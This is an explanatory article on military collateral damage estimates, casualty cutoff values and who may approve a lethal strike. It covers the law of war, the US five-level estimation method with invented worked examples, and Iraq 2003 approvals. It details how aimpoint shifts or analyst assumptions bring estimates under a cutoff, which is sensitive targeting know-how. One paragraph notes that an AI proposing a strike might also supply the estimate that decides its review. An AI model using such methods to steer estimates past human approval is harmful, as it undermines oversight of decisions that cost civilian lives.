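# Collateral damage estimates and who may approve a lethal strike

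## Estimated civilian deaths and the right to approve a strike

A collateral damage estimate is a prediction, made before a military strike, of the harm it will do to civilians and civilian objects. Several armed forces use it to decide who may order the strike. A mid-ranking officer can approve a strike if staff expect it to kill only the target, but if they expect it to kill many bystanders, the decision goes to a general, a defence minister or a head of government. The United States developed the best-known method of making the estimate, and NATO uses it too. American officers used the term "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" (NCV, or cutoff value) for the number of expected civilian deaths above which the decision moves to a higher rank.

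Suppose an army is at war with an armed group, and a drone crew sees a man they take for the commander of the group's rocket units walk into an apartment block at nine in the evening. About forty people live there. Staff in the operations centre think one bomb, set to explode inside his third-floor flat, would kill him, and they predict it would also kill seven civilians. The colonel on duty may order strikes with an estimate of five civilian deaths or fewer. Somebody must decide whether the man is who the crew think he is, whether another weapon or another time would spare the neighbours, whether seven deaths are too many for what his death would achieve, and whether to drop the bomb. The colonel and his staff can work on all of these questions, but because the estimate exceeds his limit, any order to strike must come from the general above him.

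### What the law requires

The attacker must first establish the man's identity. Armies use the term positive identification for the finding that a target is what the attacker believes it to be. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective, and divides the finding into function and location. Here, the attacker must find that the man commands rocket units and that he is in that flat. Writers with military service explained in Just Security, an online law journal, that where nobody on the ground can see the target, a force's orders might require two kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. If the drone crew loses track of the man, it has to identify him again before anyone may fire.

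Correctly identifying a target does not show who else a strike could harm. A crew that has followed one man for a week may not know who sleeps on the floor above him. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of war) therefore treats the target's status, the weighing of civilian harm and the precautions as separate decisions, each of which needs its own assessment of the quality of the intelligence.

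The main legal text protecting the neighbours is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires an attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm as far as feasible, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. In the invented case, that might mean using a smaller warhead, sending a second drone to look for people in the street, or waiting until the man drives off alone. Because these precautions only have to be feasible, the colonel need not take the second drone away from troops who need it more.

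If some civilian harm remains after all that, the attacker must still apply the rule of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker may expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States is not a party to the protocol. But Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in the Red Cross's study of customary law, concluded that state practice has made the rule binding as custom, in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The test looks forward: an investigator has to judge the commander on what he knew or should have known when he gave the order, and not on how many bodies turned up afterwards. (For a criminal conviction the statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar, harm that was "clearly excessive".)

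Gillard (2018) divides the proportionality test into steps. The attacker identifies the harm the attack would cause, determines which of it is reasonably foreseeable, gives that harm a weight, and balances it against the weight of the military advantage. Injury includes disease, and she sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm.

The proportionality rule sets no number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive, and lawyers have not agreed on one. In April 2007, on a course for American army lawyers before a deployment to Iraq, Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. The panelists were a legal planner from the Israeli military, a Red Cross legal adviser and a prominent American commentator, and their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable. Experts had made little more progress nine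 years later. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a meeting of around 20 military, academic and government specialists in Quebec in June 2016. One of them described a case much like the apartment block, in which a strike on a house would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and would damage a nearby school. That expert saw no clear answer. Most of the others still thought the rule workable, and several thought commanders may disagree about a particular strike but share an idea of the outer limit.

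### The estimate and the cutoff value

The staff's casualty estimate of seven covers only one side of the legal test, and does not measure the military value of killing the rocket commander. It is a forecast based on factors such as population density, the strength of the building, the time of day and the choice of weapon, and it can be wrong even when analysts calculate it properly. The Quebec experts called estimation a scientific and statistical tool, not a proportionality assessment. NATO likewise instructs its commanders that the estimate should aid their judgement and not replace it.

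The casualty estimate is an incomplete measure of civilian harm because the legal test covers homes as well as lives. In the discussion that Gisel recorded, apartments that house six families weighed more than the same apartments with two, even if everybody was out at the time of the strike and the casualty estimate was therefore zero.

A government or a senior commander, rather than the treaty or the analysts, set the colonel's limit of five and wrote it into the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when, against whom and with whose approval it may use force. These rules can also restrict where and at what hour a force may strike and which munitions it may use. NATO allows its targeting guidance to be stricter than the law but never looser.

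The number determines who has approval authority, the right to order a given strike. A NATO commander who holds this authority may delegate it to a subordinate, if his own orders permit, after considering the type of target, the risk and the level of collateral damage. In an example from Just Security, the rules might require a one-star general, rather than a lower-ranking targeting team, to approve a strike estimated to kill two civilians. According to Just Security, American doctrine has since dropped the term NCV, although the rules of engagement still tie authority to a tolerated number of casualties. Some NATO members have treated the number more strictly, as a limit their forces must stay within.

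So a strike can fall under the cutoff value and still be illegal. If the man in the flat were a driver for the rocket units, whom the group could replace by morning, and the estimate were four deaths, the colonel would have the authority to order the strike. But he would very probably break the law by doing so, since it is hard to see how killing four neighbours would not be excessive for one driver. NATO tells its commanders that they must judge whether the harm is excessive for each target even "within approved collateral damage levels". Commanders can easily forget this under pressure. One of the Quebec experts worried that commanders with a checklist look only at whether they have ticked all the boxes, and they can easily treat an estimate below the limit as one of those boxes.

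A strike that the colonel cannot approve may still be lawful. If the rocket commander is about to order a salvo at a city, seven expected deaths may well not be excessive, and the general can then lawfully approve the strike. Some of the experts in Quebec thought that standing orders of this kind go further than the law requires, because an officer has to refer a strike upward even when its military value makes it plainly lawful. But the general cannot approve excessive harm. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm that an attack may be expected to cause. The ceiling depends on the military advantage at stake, and even a president cannot raise it by order.

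A cutoff value does not account for military advantage. Some armed forces use a matrix that does, according to the experts in Gisel. Officers rank the advantage and the expected harm as low, medium or high. They immediately treat low advantage combined with high harm as excessive, and they refer the decision up the chain of command for certain other combinations.

### Planned strikes, dynamic strikes and self-defence

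How much of this anyone can do depends on the time available. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, mainly distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, the staff prepare a strike in advance against a target they know exists, either for a set hour or to be ready on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The man in the flat could fall into either category. If the army has known for a month that he visits every Thursday, analysts have time to count the residents and lawyers have time to read the file. If the crew spots him at nine and expects him to leave at half past, the colonel has only minutes to decide.

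The legal test is the same in both cases. All the experts in Quebec agreed that an attacker who strikes a target of opportunity must still estimate the harm and weigh it, using whatever information is available. One of them had seen more strikes on such targets called off than carried out. The Just Security article describes a quicker "field" estimate, which pilots, drone operators or the soldiers who direct aircraft from the ground can make when there is no time for the full procedure. It acknowledges that civilians are at greatest risk when there is little time to deliberate.

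Standing orders that set a casualty limit generally make an exception for self-defence strikes, which are those justified by an imminent threat to friendly forces. NATO states that its targeting procedures do not limit self-defence. Belgium entered a reservation to how the same document depicts this, insisting that the law of armed conflict applies in self-defence too. Self-defence strikes are exempt from the approval process but must still comply with the law. The Quebec experts agreed in principle, but admitted that soldiers in an ambush, who may not be able to put their heads out of the vehicle, can rarely weigh anything. How officers classify a strike can therefore determine whether a general ever hears of it.

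### Why armies use tiers

One reason is political: governments can lose support at home and abroad over civilian deaths, so they want to make the riskiest decisions themselves. In NATO, a target that exceeds the field commander's authority goes to the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, who can approve it, reject it or refer it to the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit. In the United States, the decision sometimes goes to the president. Margulies (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that President Biden asked about the risk of collateral damage before he approved the 2022 strike on the Al Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri. In *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a 2017 United Nations compilation, Bagshaw recommended that a higher level of command approve any use of explosive weapons in populated areas. The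 reasons were partly political and partly practical, since a higher headquarters adds scrutiny and can draw on more intelligence and surveillance.

Armies also want their commanders to make similar decisions in similar cases. Participants at the Quebec meeting heard about research in which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios. Several argued that referral upward helps, because the senior officer has more experience, more lawyers and more distance from the fighting. He is also less likely to go ahead merely because his people have spent weeks tracking the target, and his subordinates have to explain to him what the strike would gain. Others objected that this only moves the problem, since nobody has defined "excessive" for the general either. That objection seems right but incomplete, because much of the colonel's difficulty comes from limited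 information and personal investment in the hunt, and the general is better placed on both. Consistency between allies is harder to achieve. The experts knew of cases in which a coalition partner that did not require referral carried out a mission in place of the force that would have needed higher approval.

The last reason is speed. If a general had to approve every strike, he would spend time on those that pose little risk to civilians, such as strikes on ammunition dumps in empty desert. NATO makes it a principle to delegate control as low as is reasonably possible. A cutoff value reserves senior officers' attention for the strikes that risk the most civilian deaths. How well this works depends on the cutoff and the number of strikes. By 2016, according to the Quebec experts, the cutoff in recent conflicts had fallen from two digits to one, and sometimes to zero. Each reduction sends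 more decisions to senior officers. According to the Just Security article, the procedures it describes come mainly from counter-insurgency, and many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, where the scale and pace of the fighting would be far greater.

The same arrangement interests people who worry about armed forces in which AI systems do most of the staff work or control the weapons. Software can compare a casualty estimate with a cutoff value instantly. Tiered force authorization, a general name for rules that require a higher approval authority as expected harm rises, would let machines act quickly where little is at risk and keep a human in charge of the most serious decisions. But the general in the invented case hears about the apartment block only because somebody below him predicted seven deaths rather than four. In a force that relies on AI, that prediction might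 come from the same system that proposed the strike.

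## The American method: five levels of analysis and a casualty cutoff

American staff estimate civilian casualties using a five-level procedure. They start with a crude, cautious check of whether any civilian building stands within reach of almost any non-nuclear weapon the United States owns, and do more detailed work only if one does. At the fifth level, they predict how many civilians the strike will kill or injure and compare that number with the cutoff value. The latest fully public edition of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which officers call instruction 3160.01B.

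Until 2009 the armed forces had one manual for estimating casualties and a separate order for the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. The Joint Chiefs of Staff merged the two in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). The 2015 edition added lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the early campaign against Islamic State. Version E, dated July 2024, is now in force, but American analysts still train on the same five levels, so the 2015 text remains a good guide to the method.

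### Five questions

Before anyone strikes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want answers to five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
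5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher level of command have to decide?

According to a footnote to question 1, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The analysts who make the estimate can do little about this. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the question to make clear that identifying the target is not mainly the analyst's job. The analyst confirms that somebody has done it, and stops work if nobody has. If a surveillance crew mistakes a family's house for a headquarters, the estimate will count the neighbours but not the family, even if every later step is done correctly, because it excludes people inside a purely military target.

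### The collateral effects radius and the hazard area

Questions 2 and 3 are about distance. For each weapon, staff look up a collateral effects radius, the distance from the point of impact within which the risk to civilians is above an accepted level. The radius combines how far the warhead's main effects reach with an allowance for the weapon landing off target.

That allowance covers two kinds of error. The weapon may miss its aimpoint, and the coordinates of the aimpoint may themselves be off. For each, weapons specialists work out the distance that contains 90% of cases, and they combine the two as a root sum of squares:

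total error = √(weapon error² + location error²)

If a hypothetical bomb lands within 6 metres of its aimpoint nine times in ten, and the coordinates are accurate to within 8 metres nine times in ten, the total error is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres. About one such bomb in ten will miss its aimpoint by more than 6 metres.

A joint technical group on munitions derives the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, rounds them up to be cautious, and publishes them in tables every year. The tables are on a classified network, so outsiders can check the logic of the method but not the individual distances.

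The analyst then draws the radius on an image of the area, as a circle around a single aimpoint, outward from the edge of a larger target, or, for an artillery barrage, outward from the edge of the zone where the shells will fall. The resulting shape is the collateral hazard area. If it contains no civilian object, the estimate at that level is "low", and the analyst stops because the strike can go ahead under the conditions attached to the level. If it does, the estimate is "high", and at Levels 1 through 4 the analyst moves on to the next level.

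For a moving vehicle, the analyst can instead draw the radius around the civilian buildings along the likely route and judge whether the vehicle will be outside all of those circles when the weapon explodes. The Joint Chiefs accept this method but warn that it carries more risk, since nobody can know exactly where a moving target will be at that moment.

### Levels 1 to 4

Level 1 takes the most work. Staff confirm the identification, draw the target's outline, check that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and ask whether the target also serves civilians. Then they draw a hazard area using one very large radius, the crudest of any level, list every civilian object inside, and look for anything that could release a toxic plume or cause a flood. The Joint Chiefs do not let analysts ignore a building because it is small. Analysts exclude only plainly uninhabitable structures, such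 as animal pens or buildings without a roof.

Much of this depends on satellite or aerial imagery, and commands should make sure before a strike that it is no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander, or a formally named deputy, can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. An analyst without recent enough imagery must tell the commander about the added risk. The rule protects much better against missing new buildings than against missing new people in existing buildings, because a school that displaced families moved into last week looks the same from above as it did in an older picture.

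For precision-guided weapons, the levels then work like this:

| Level | What staff decide | Accepted risk at the edge of the radius | What "low" allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the weapon yet | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | To use a guided weapon, with either a single warhead or a cluster of small ones | Same as Level 1 | Almost any guided weapon of that kind |
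| 3 | The warhead and its fuze | Same as Level 1 | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | To explode the warhead underground or inside the target, and what kind of buildings stand nearby | Under 1% structural damage to civilian buildings from blast | That warhead with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | Where and when to strike, given the number of people nearby | The cutoff value | A strike at the hours when the estimate is within the cutoff |

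At Level 2, analysts can measure from the outline of the whole target, which covers every aimpoint the pilots might choose. If a civilian building falls within the hazard distance, they measure again from each intended aimpoint. A target with several aimpoints gets the worst result among them, so a compound with aimpoints rated 2 Low, 3 Low and 4 Low is rated 4 Low.

A "serious" wound is one that incapacitates a person and sends them to a medical facility. Levels 1 to 3 assume a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A "low" result can still leave some risk of serious wounds. If 20 people stood just beyond the edge of the radius, the threshold would allow an expected total of just under two serious wounds, and the official result would still be "low" with no casualty count. In practice the risk would often be smaller, because the tables already include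 the allowance for a miss and the values are rounded up.

At Level 4 the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors rather than in the open, and that the main danger to them is a building collapsing. The bomb has to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments, and the analyst can then use a radius for blast damage to the type of building nearby. The Joint Chiefs define the threshold for this damage in two different ways, as less than 1% structural damage in one passage and as less than a 1% probability of such damage in another. They also concede that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown out by a blast, although forces have seen in operations that it is a significant hazard.

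Analysts assume that people are indoors because nobody can predict exactly where individuals will be walking. But if intelligence shows that a crowd, such as a football match, a parade or rush-hour traffic, will be within the wider Level 3 radius, the analyst must go on to Level 5 and count the people there. Analysts also treat tents as outdoor places, since canvas does not stop fragments.

The conditions grow stricter with each level, which limits the attacker's choice of weapons. Pilots can use nearly any weapon against a target at 1 Low, but at 4 Low they must use a particular warhead with a delayed fuze. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a balance between the risks to civilians, the mission and their own forces, and they warn analysts not to shrink the hazard area so far that the weapon is no longer effective.

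### Ways to shrink the hazard area

For Question 3, staff look for a less harmful way to attack, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorise five techniques. The most effective against fragments is the delayed fuze, which lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes. But an underground explosion throws earth and rubble out of the crater, so at Level 3 the analyst uses a separate radius for that debris.

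A proximity fuze sets the warhead off in the air. Less blast reaches buildings and nothing penetrates a roof, but more fragments fall on anyone outside. The Joint Chiefs recommend it for artillery at Level 4, where they assume that civilians have taken cover, but it would be a bad choice above a busy market.

Staff can also recommend a direction of attack. Weapons tests show that most of the lethal effects travel forward along the weapon's path, so a bomb that flies parallel to a row of houses, or away from it, endangers fewer of the people inside. For guided bombs this is only a recommendation, and a pilot facing anti-aircraft fire may be unable to follow it.

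Shielding depends on what stands between the aimpoint and the civilians. If a solid building or a thick stand of trees would block the weapon's effects, the analyst may leave the house behind it out of the casualty estimate. The last technique is to move the aimpoint, for example to the far corner of a warehouse, so that the hazard area no longer touches the neighbouring homes. This sometimes allows a larger bomb.

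Commanders may try other methods, but staff cannot present an estimate that relies only on those methods. Staff must also tell the commander the assumptions and uncertainties behind whatever technique they used.

### Level 5: counting people

A target reaches Level 5 when none of this keeps civilian buildings out of the hazard area. Some targets must go to Level 5 regardless, including "dual-use" targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians, as power stations often do, and targets where the enemy has placed civilians as human shields. Any target that reaches Level 5 stays at that level.

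For each civilian building or outdoor place that the weapon would affect, the analyst fills in a line of a worksheet:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors times the share of the building inside the radius. The analyst estimates that share and rounds it to a multiple of 5%. Population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, comes from a table with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The table has a row for each kind of place, from slum housing and museums to chemical plants and stadiums. The Joint Chiefs publish only a blank version of the table, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre, produces the figures for each country or region.

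The casualty factor is the fraction of the people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, and it can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For a bomb that explodes underground or inside its target, the analyst divides the Level 4 radius in half. A building with any part in the inner half gets 1.0, and a building that is only in the outer half gets 0.25. Outdoor places always get 1.0.

The analyst adds up the lines separately for day, night and special events, adds any human shields and any casualties that other agencies predict from toxic plumes or floods, and then rounds up to a whole number. The count includes shields whom the enemy forced or tricked and those whose status is unknown, but not voluntary shields, whom American policy treats as taking part in the fighting. The glossary's definition of a casualty includes the injured, so the result is a prediction of dead and injured together,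 though people often read it as a number of deaths.

All the figures in this example, including the population densities, are invented. An army wants to destroy a house that a rocket unit uses as its headquarters. An apartment block and a shop stand nearby. The block has 7,200 square feet of floor space, 25% of it inside the radius, and one corner reaches into the inner half. The shop has 600 square feet, 50% of it inside the radius, and that part is all in the outer half. The block holds 8 people per 1,000 square feet by night and 3 by day. The shop holds nobody by night and 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day.

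| | Affected square feet | Factor | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 1,800 | 1.0 | 1.8 × 8 × 1.0 = 14.4 | 1.8 × 3 × 1.0 = 5.4 |
| Shop | 300 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0.3 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Sum | | | 14.4 | 6.15 |
| Estimate, rounded up | | | 15 | 7 |

If the rules of engagement set the cutoff value at 10, only the night estimate exceeds it, so the target is "5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only". If the cutoff is 5, both estimates exceed it, so the target is "5 High" and the decision goes to a higher authority.

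Before sending the request up, the staff would probably ask whether the bomb could land somewhere else. Suppose they move the aimpoint to the far side of the headquarters, so that the block no longer touches the inner half of the radius. The block's factor drops from 1.0 to 0.25. A real shift would also change how much of each building is affected, but this example keeps those shares fixed to isolate the effect of the factor. The night estimate becomes 3.6, which rounds up to 4. The day estimate becomes 1.35 + 0.75 = 2.1, which rounds up to 3. Both are now within a cutoff of 5, so the commander can strike at any hour without asking permission.

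Any contact with the inner half changes the factor for all of the block's affected area, so a difference of a few metres can quadruple the block's part of the estimate. The effects of a real explosion don't change so abruptly. The Joint Chiefs wanted a method simple enough for analysts to repeat by hand under time pressure, and using two fixed factors is one of the compromises that required.

The estimate is higher when civilians live in the target itself. If the rocket unit had its headquarters on one floor of the apartment block, the analyst would probably have to treat the block as dual-use. The factor for a dual-use building is always 1.0. The analyst measures the affected share with the wider Level 3 radius for a bomb without a delayed fuze, since he cannot assume that anything protects the residents from fragments. If that radius covered the whole block, the night estimate would be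 7.2 × 8 = 57.6, or 58 people. If the analyst knew from surveillance how many people lived there, he would use that number instead.

### "5 High" and the review of sensitive targets

Level 5 is the only level at which "high" can be the final result. A target is 5 High when the day, night and special-event estimates are all above the cutoff value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then require approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless orders have delegated the authority. If even one estimate is at or below the cutoff, the target is 5 Low for that period. With a cutoff of 10, a strike that staff expect to kill or injure ten civilians is therefore 5 Low, and the Joint Chiefs warn in bold type that commanders assume significant risk with any Level 5 target. With a cutoff of zero, a single house that adds a tenth of a person to the estimate is enough to send the decision to a higher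 authority, because analysts round up.

A 5 High target goes through the sensitive target approval and review process, the Pentagon's procedure for strikes that the Secretary of Defense or the President should see first. Expected casualties are only one reason a target may be sensitive. Commanders must also weigh political consequences and other serious effects against thresholds usually set in the operation's rules of engagement. A strike whose effects would cross an international border is sensitive even if nobody lives nearby. An attack on a chemical plant, or on a canal raised above the surrounding land, may also be sensitive because a toxic cloud or a flood could widen the conflict.

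The Secretary of Defense or the President sets the casualty cutoff for each operation, since the method does not specify one. Where they have not set a cutoff, the regional commander may issue his own limits within the law. The orders that set the cutoff can also delegate the authority to approve a 5 High strike. Civilian leaders in Washington hold that authority only by default, so a government that finds this too slow can delegate it without changing the method.

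The worksheet also covers only part of question 5 in the general list, which asks whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher authority. The Joint Chiefs' explanation of what Level 5 achieves includes only the second part. This is accurate, because the worksheet has no line for military advantage.

### How much rests on judgement

Most of the formula's inputs depend on the analyst's judgment. He decides how much of the apartment block lies inside the radius, which row of the density table fits a building that might be a workshop or a home, and whether a wall is thick enough to shield the house behind it. At Level 4 he picks the building type, often from an overhead picture, and can enter "unknown" if he cannot tell. When several buildings of different strength stand near the target, the Joint Chiefs let him measure with the nearest one, the weakest one, or each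 separately, but ask him to be consistent and to record his assumptions. Using the weakest tends to give a higher casualty estimate than using a stronger one.

In the invented example, with the original aimpoint and a cutoff of 10, a small change in the analyst's judgement can change who decides on a night attack. If the analyst judges that 15% of the block is inside the radius instead of 25%, the night estimate falls from 15 to 9. If he keeps 25% but assumes the block holds 5.5 people per 1,000 square feet instead of 8, the estimate is 9.9, which rounds up to 10. In either case the local commander may approve the night strike, and reasonable analysts could differ by that much. A judgement that 45% of the block is affected raises the day estimate to 11, which puts the strike over the cutoff at any hour.

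Population density is probably the weakest input. The tables give what is normal for a kind of building in a given culture, but war changes where people sleep. Families who have fled one district may be living three to a flat in another, or on the floor of a shop that the table lists as empty at night. The Joint Chiefs allow staff to replace the table with better information, such as a ground commander's assessment or days of video that show who comes and goes. The new figure is valid only while the surveillance and the identification hold. The estimate is therefore best where the army has been watching for a long time, and much less reliable in a neighbourhood that is new to analysts, where they have only the table.

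The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the method a mix of probability, statistics and "operational art", and say that nobody should ever portray a Level 5 result as a precise "casualty count". But the cutoff rule uses it as one. The local commander may decide on a strike with an estimate of 10 but not one with an estimate of 11, although the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. An analyst who knows the cutoff also knows which assumption would keep the decision at his own headquarters. Even an honest analyst can easily stop looking for problems once the number is low enough.

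### Estimates in the field

The method described so far assumes trained analysts at desks. A field estimate is quicker and usually spoken, and the force should document it afterwards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. They want it to use the same radius tables and concepts, with at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the strike.

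Field estimates normally may not include Level 4. That makes sense because Level 4 depends on recognising types of buildings and assuming that everyone is indoors, neither of which is easy from a cockpit. Regional commanders decide who may make field estimates, so practice can vary from one war to another.

### What the method leaves out

The most obvious omission is passers-by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude pedestrians and passing cars unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. If nobody has watched the road outside the rocket headquarters, its traffic adds nothing to the estimate, even if the road is the main route to a market.

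Analysts also do not count the effect of secondary explosions, the blasts that a strike can set off in ammunition or fuel at the target. The Joint Chiefs say nobody can consistently measure or predict them. They ask commanders to stay aware of the risk, and strikes on the Iraqi cities of Hawija and Mosul showed how deadly these explosions can be. The omission is odd because armies use the method to plan attacks on weapons stores, where they expect to find explosives.

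The tables also assume that the weapon works. A bomb can land far outside the hazard area if its guidance fails or the pilot releases it in a way the planners did not foresee. The tables assume rolling ground with soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs note that the radius can be significantly larger on flat open ground. Deserts, jungles and hard soil can also change the effects.

The method does not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns, or cannon and rockets of up to 105 millimetres fired directly from aircraft. The reason given is that the danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds scatter, not from the size of the explosion. That may be true of a machine gun, but the explosion of a tank's 120-millimetre shell can also endanger people near the target. Staff can assess cluster munitions and long-range rocket-assisted shells only up to Level 3, because unexploded bomblets and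 large errors make the estimates too hard to refine further. Nuclear and cyber weapons need other procedures, and in 2015 the armed forces had no joint method for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations.

The Joint Chiefs state that the method does not limit a commander's right to defend his forces, including when troops are already under fire. They add that it should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target that appears suddenly. A commander who fires in self-defence must still obey the law of war, but he does not need a casualty estimate, so there is no number to compare with the cutoff value.

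### Does the estimate predict anything?

Almost all the listed omissions would make the real toll higher than the estimate, but several features of the method raise the estimate. The radius tables use the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead, and the density tables start from maximum occupancy. Analysts also count everyone in the inner half as a casualty and round the total up. Comparing predictions with actual casualties is the only way to tell which set of errors is larger.

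The American armed forces had apparently not checked their casualty estimates against real-world data by the start of 2021. Around the time of President Biden's inauguration, the trade newspaper Defense Daily reported on a 2018 study that Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, had co-written. The study concluded that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". A 2010 study for the Joint Staff, which Lewis also worked on, had already called for such a check. Lewis had been pressing the same recommendation for a decade and is not a neutral observer, but the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction gives his claim some support. It lists weapons tests and combat observations as sources for the technical data, but gives no figure for how often casualty estimates turn out right.

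Weapon effects and population estimates need separate tests. An engineer can confirm that a certain bomb cracks a brick wall at a certain distance without confirming that the flats behind the wall held eight people per 1,000 square feet on the night of the strike. Lewis told the newspaper that strikes on buildings were systematically causing civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them. If he is right, the errors are worst in towns, where the estimate matters most. According to the 2018 study, a proper comparison might also find situations where analysts overestimate, in which case commanders could strike more freely without harming more people than they expect.

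Analysts use a program called DCiDE, short for the Digital Precision Strike Suite's collateral damage estimation tool, which the joint forces had made mandatory, according to a 2019 Air Force document. United States Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that the method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that such tools need direct input from trained analysts. The Pentagon had released nothing on how well the program reduces civilian casualties. A program can draw the radius and add the columns correctly, but it still relies on someone's estimate of how many people live in the block.

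### The current version, and the French one

The public knows little about what has changed since 2015. Version C, which Central Command used against Islamic State, is classified. For version E, the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows what new analysts learn. The school, which the Joint Staff runs in Virginia, cites the July 2024 text as its authority. Its students still work through Levels 1 to 5, with the longest lesson on Level 5, and still fill in a casualty worksheet and use the radius tables. The syllabus does not mention a cutoff value, which American doctrine dropped in 2018, so outsiders cannot tell from it what number students compare their results with. It also does not make clear whether the exclusions, the two casualty factors or the imagery rule have changed.

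The course lasts five days, about 40 hours, and qualifies its graduates to produce these estimates. Students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either must retake the whole course. Students may use a calculator on the practical exam. The software lesson comes after the exams, and students don't have to pass it. Under the 2015 rules, graduates also had to complete certification at their own headquarters, with supervised estimates and training in the local rules of engagement, before they could work on real strikes.

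France uses the American method of estimating collateral damage. Its national targeting centre at Creil teaches the Joint Targeting School's course, as do schools in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain. These schools may adapt the course's description and administration, but in the lessons, exercises and exams they may change only the lesson codes and the welcome briefing. A French analyst and an American one should therefore get the same result from the same inputs. French doctrine has to differ on who approves the strike, because the American rule that sends a 5 High target to the Secretary of Defense or the President cannot bind a French commander, who answers to his own government's rules of engagement. Two allies can therefore calculate 15 casualties for the same house but need approval at different levels, such as a minister in one country and a colonel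 in the other.

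## Iraq, 2003: strikes expected to kill thirty civilians go to the Secretary of Defense

Senior commanders and politicians helped decide on sensitive strikes before 2003. By most accounts, American commanders took closer control of strikes on Baghdad after American bombs killed hundreds of civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in February 1991, and NATO governments reviewed the riskiest targets during the Kosovo war of 1999. For the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the cutoff is also public. Strikes expected to kill thirty civilians went to the Secretary of Defense.

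During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld for any planned strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for every one. *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), published in the New York Times on 20 July 2003, attributes this account to Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the allied air war and was presenting its lessons to officers at an air base in Nevada. The Washington Post reported the limit on the same day.

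Later accounts differ on whether the limit was thirty deaths or thirty casualties. Marc Garlasco, who was chief of high-value targeting on the Pentagon's Joint Staff during the invasion, told CBS News' *Bombing Afghanistan* (2007) that planners could accept up to 29 deaths, and that at 30 they had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of its report *Off Target* (2003), gives the limit as thirty civilian "casualties". That could be a much stricter rule, because casualties include the wounded, as Human Rights Watch (2003) noted in its press release. Thirty deaths is the more likely reading, because most accounts give the limit in deaths and Garlasco worked with the number every day. He said on the radio programme This American Life's *What's In A Number?* that he had no idea how anyone had arrived at thirty.

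By Gordon's figures, allied aircraft made about 20,000 strikes, so only about one in 400 went to Rumsfeld's office under this rule. Most of the others (about 15,800) hit Iraqi ground forces, often far from any town.

The approval of all of the more than 50 requests may have been rubber-stamping, but staff may also have dropped or reworked doubtful strikes before anyone in Washington saw them. A senior official at Central Command told Human Rights Watch that his staff had listed 24 to 28 targets with high estimates, all connected with the command of Iraqi forces. They briefed these "all the way to Bush", who heard how many civilians would probably die even if everything went well. Aircraft hit 20 of them. That count is hard to reconcile with Moseley's. He may have counted strikes where the official counted targets, or included requests made after the war began, but neither man explained the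 difference.

### Getting an estimate under thirty

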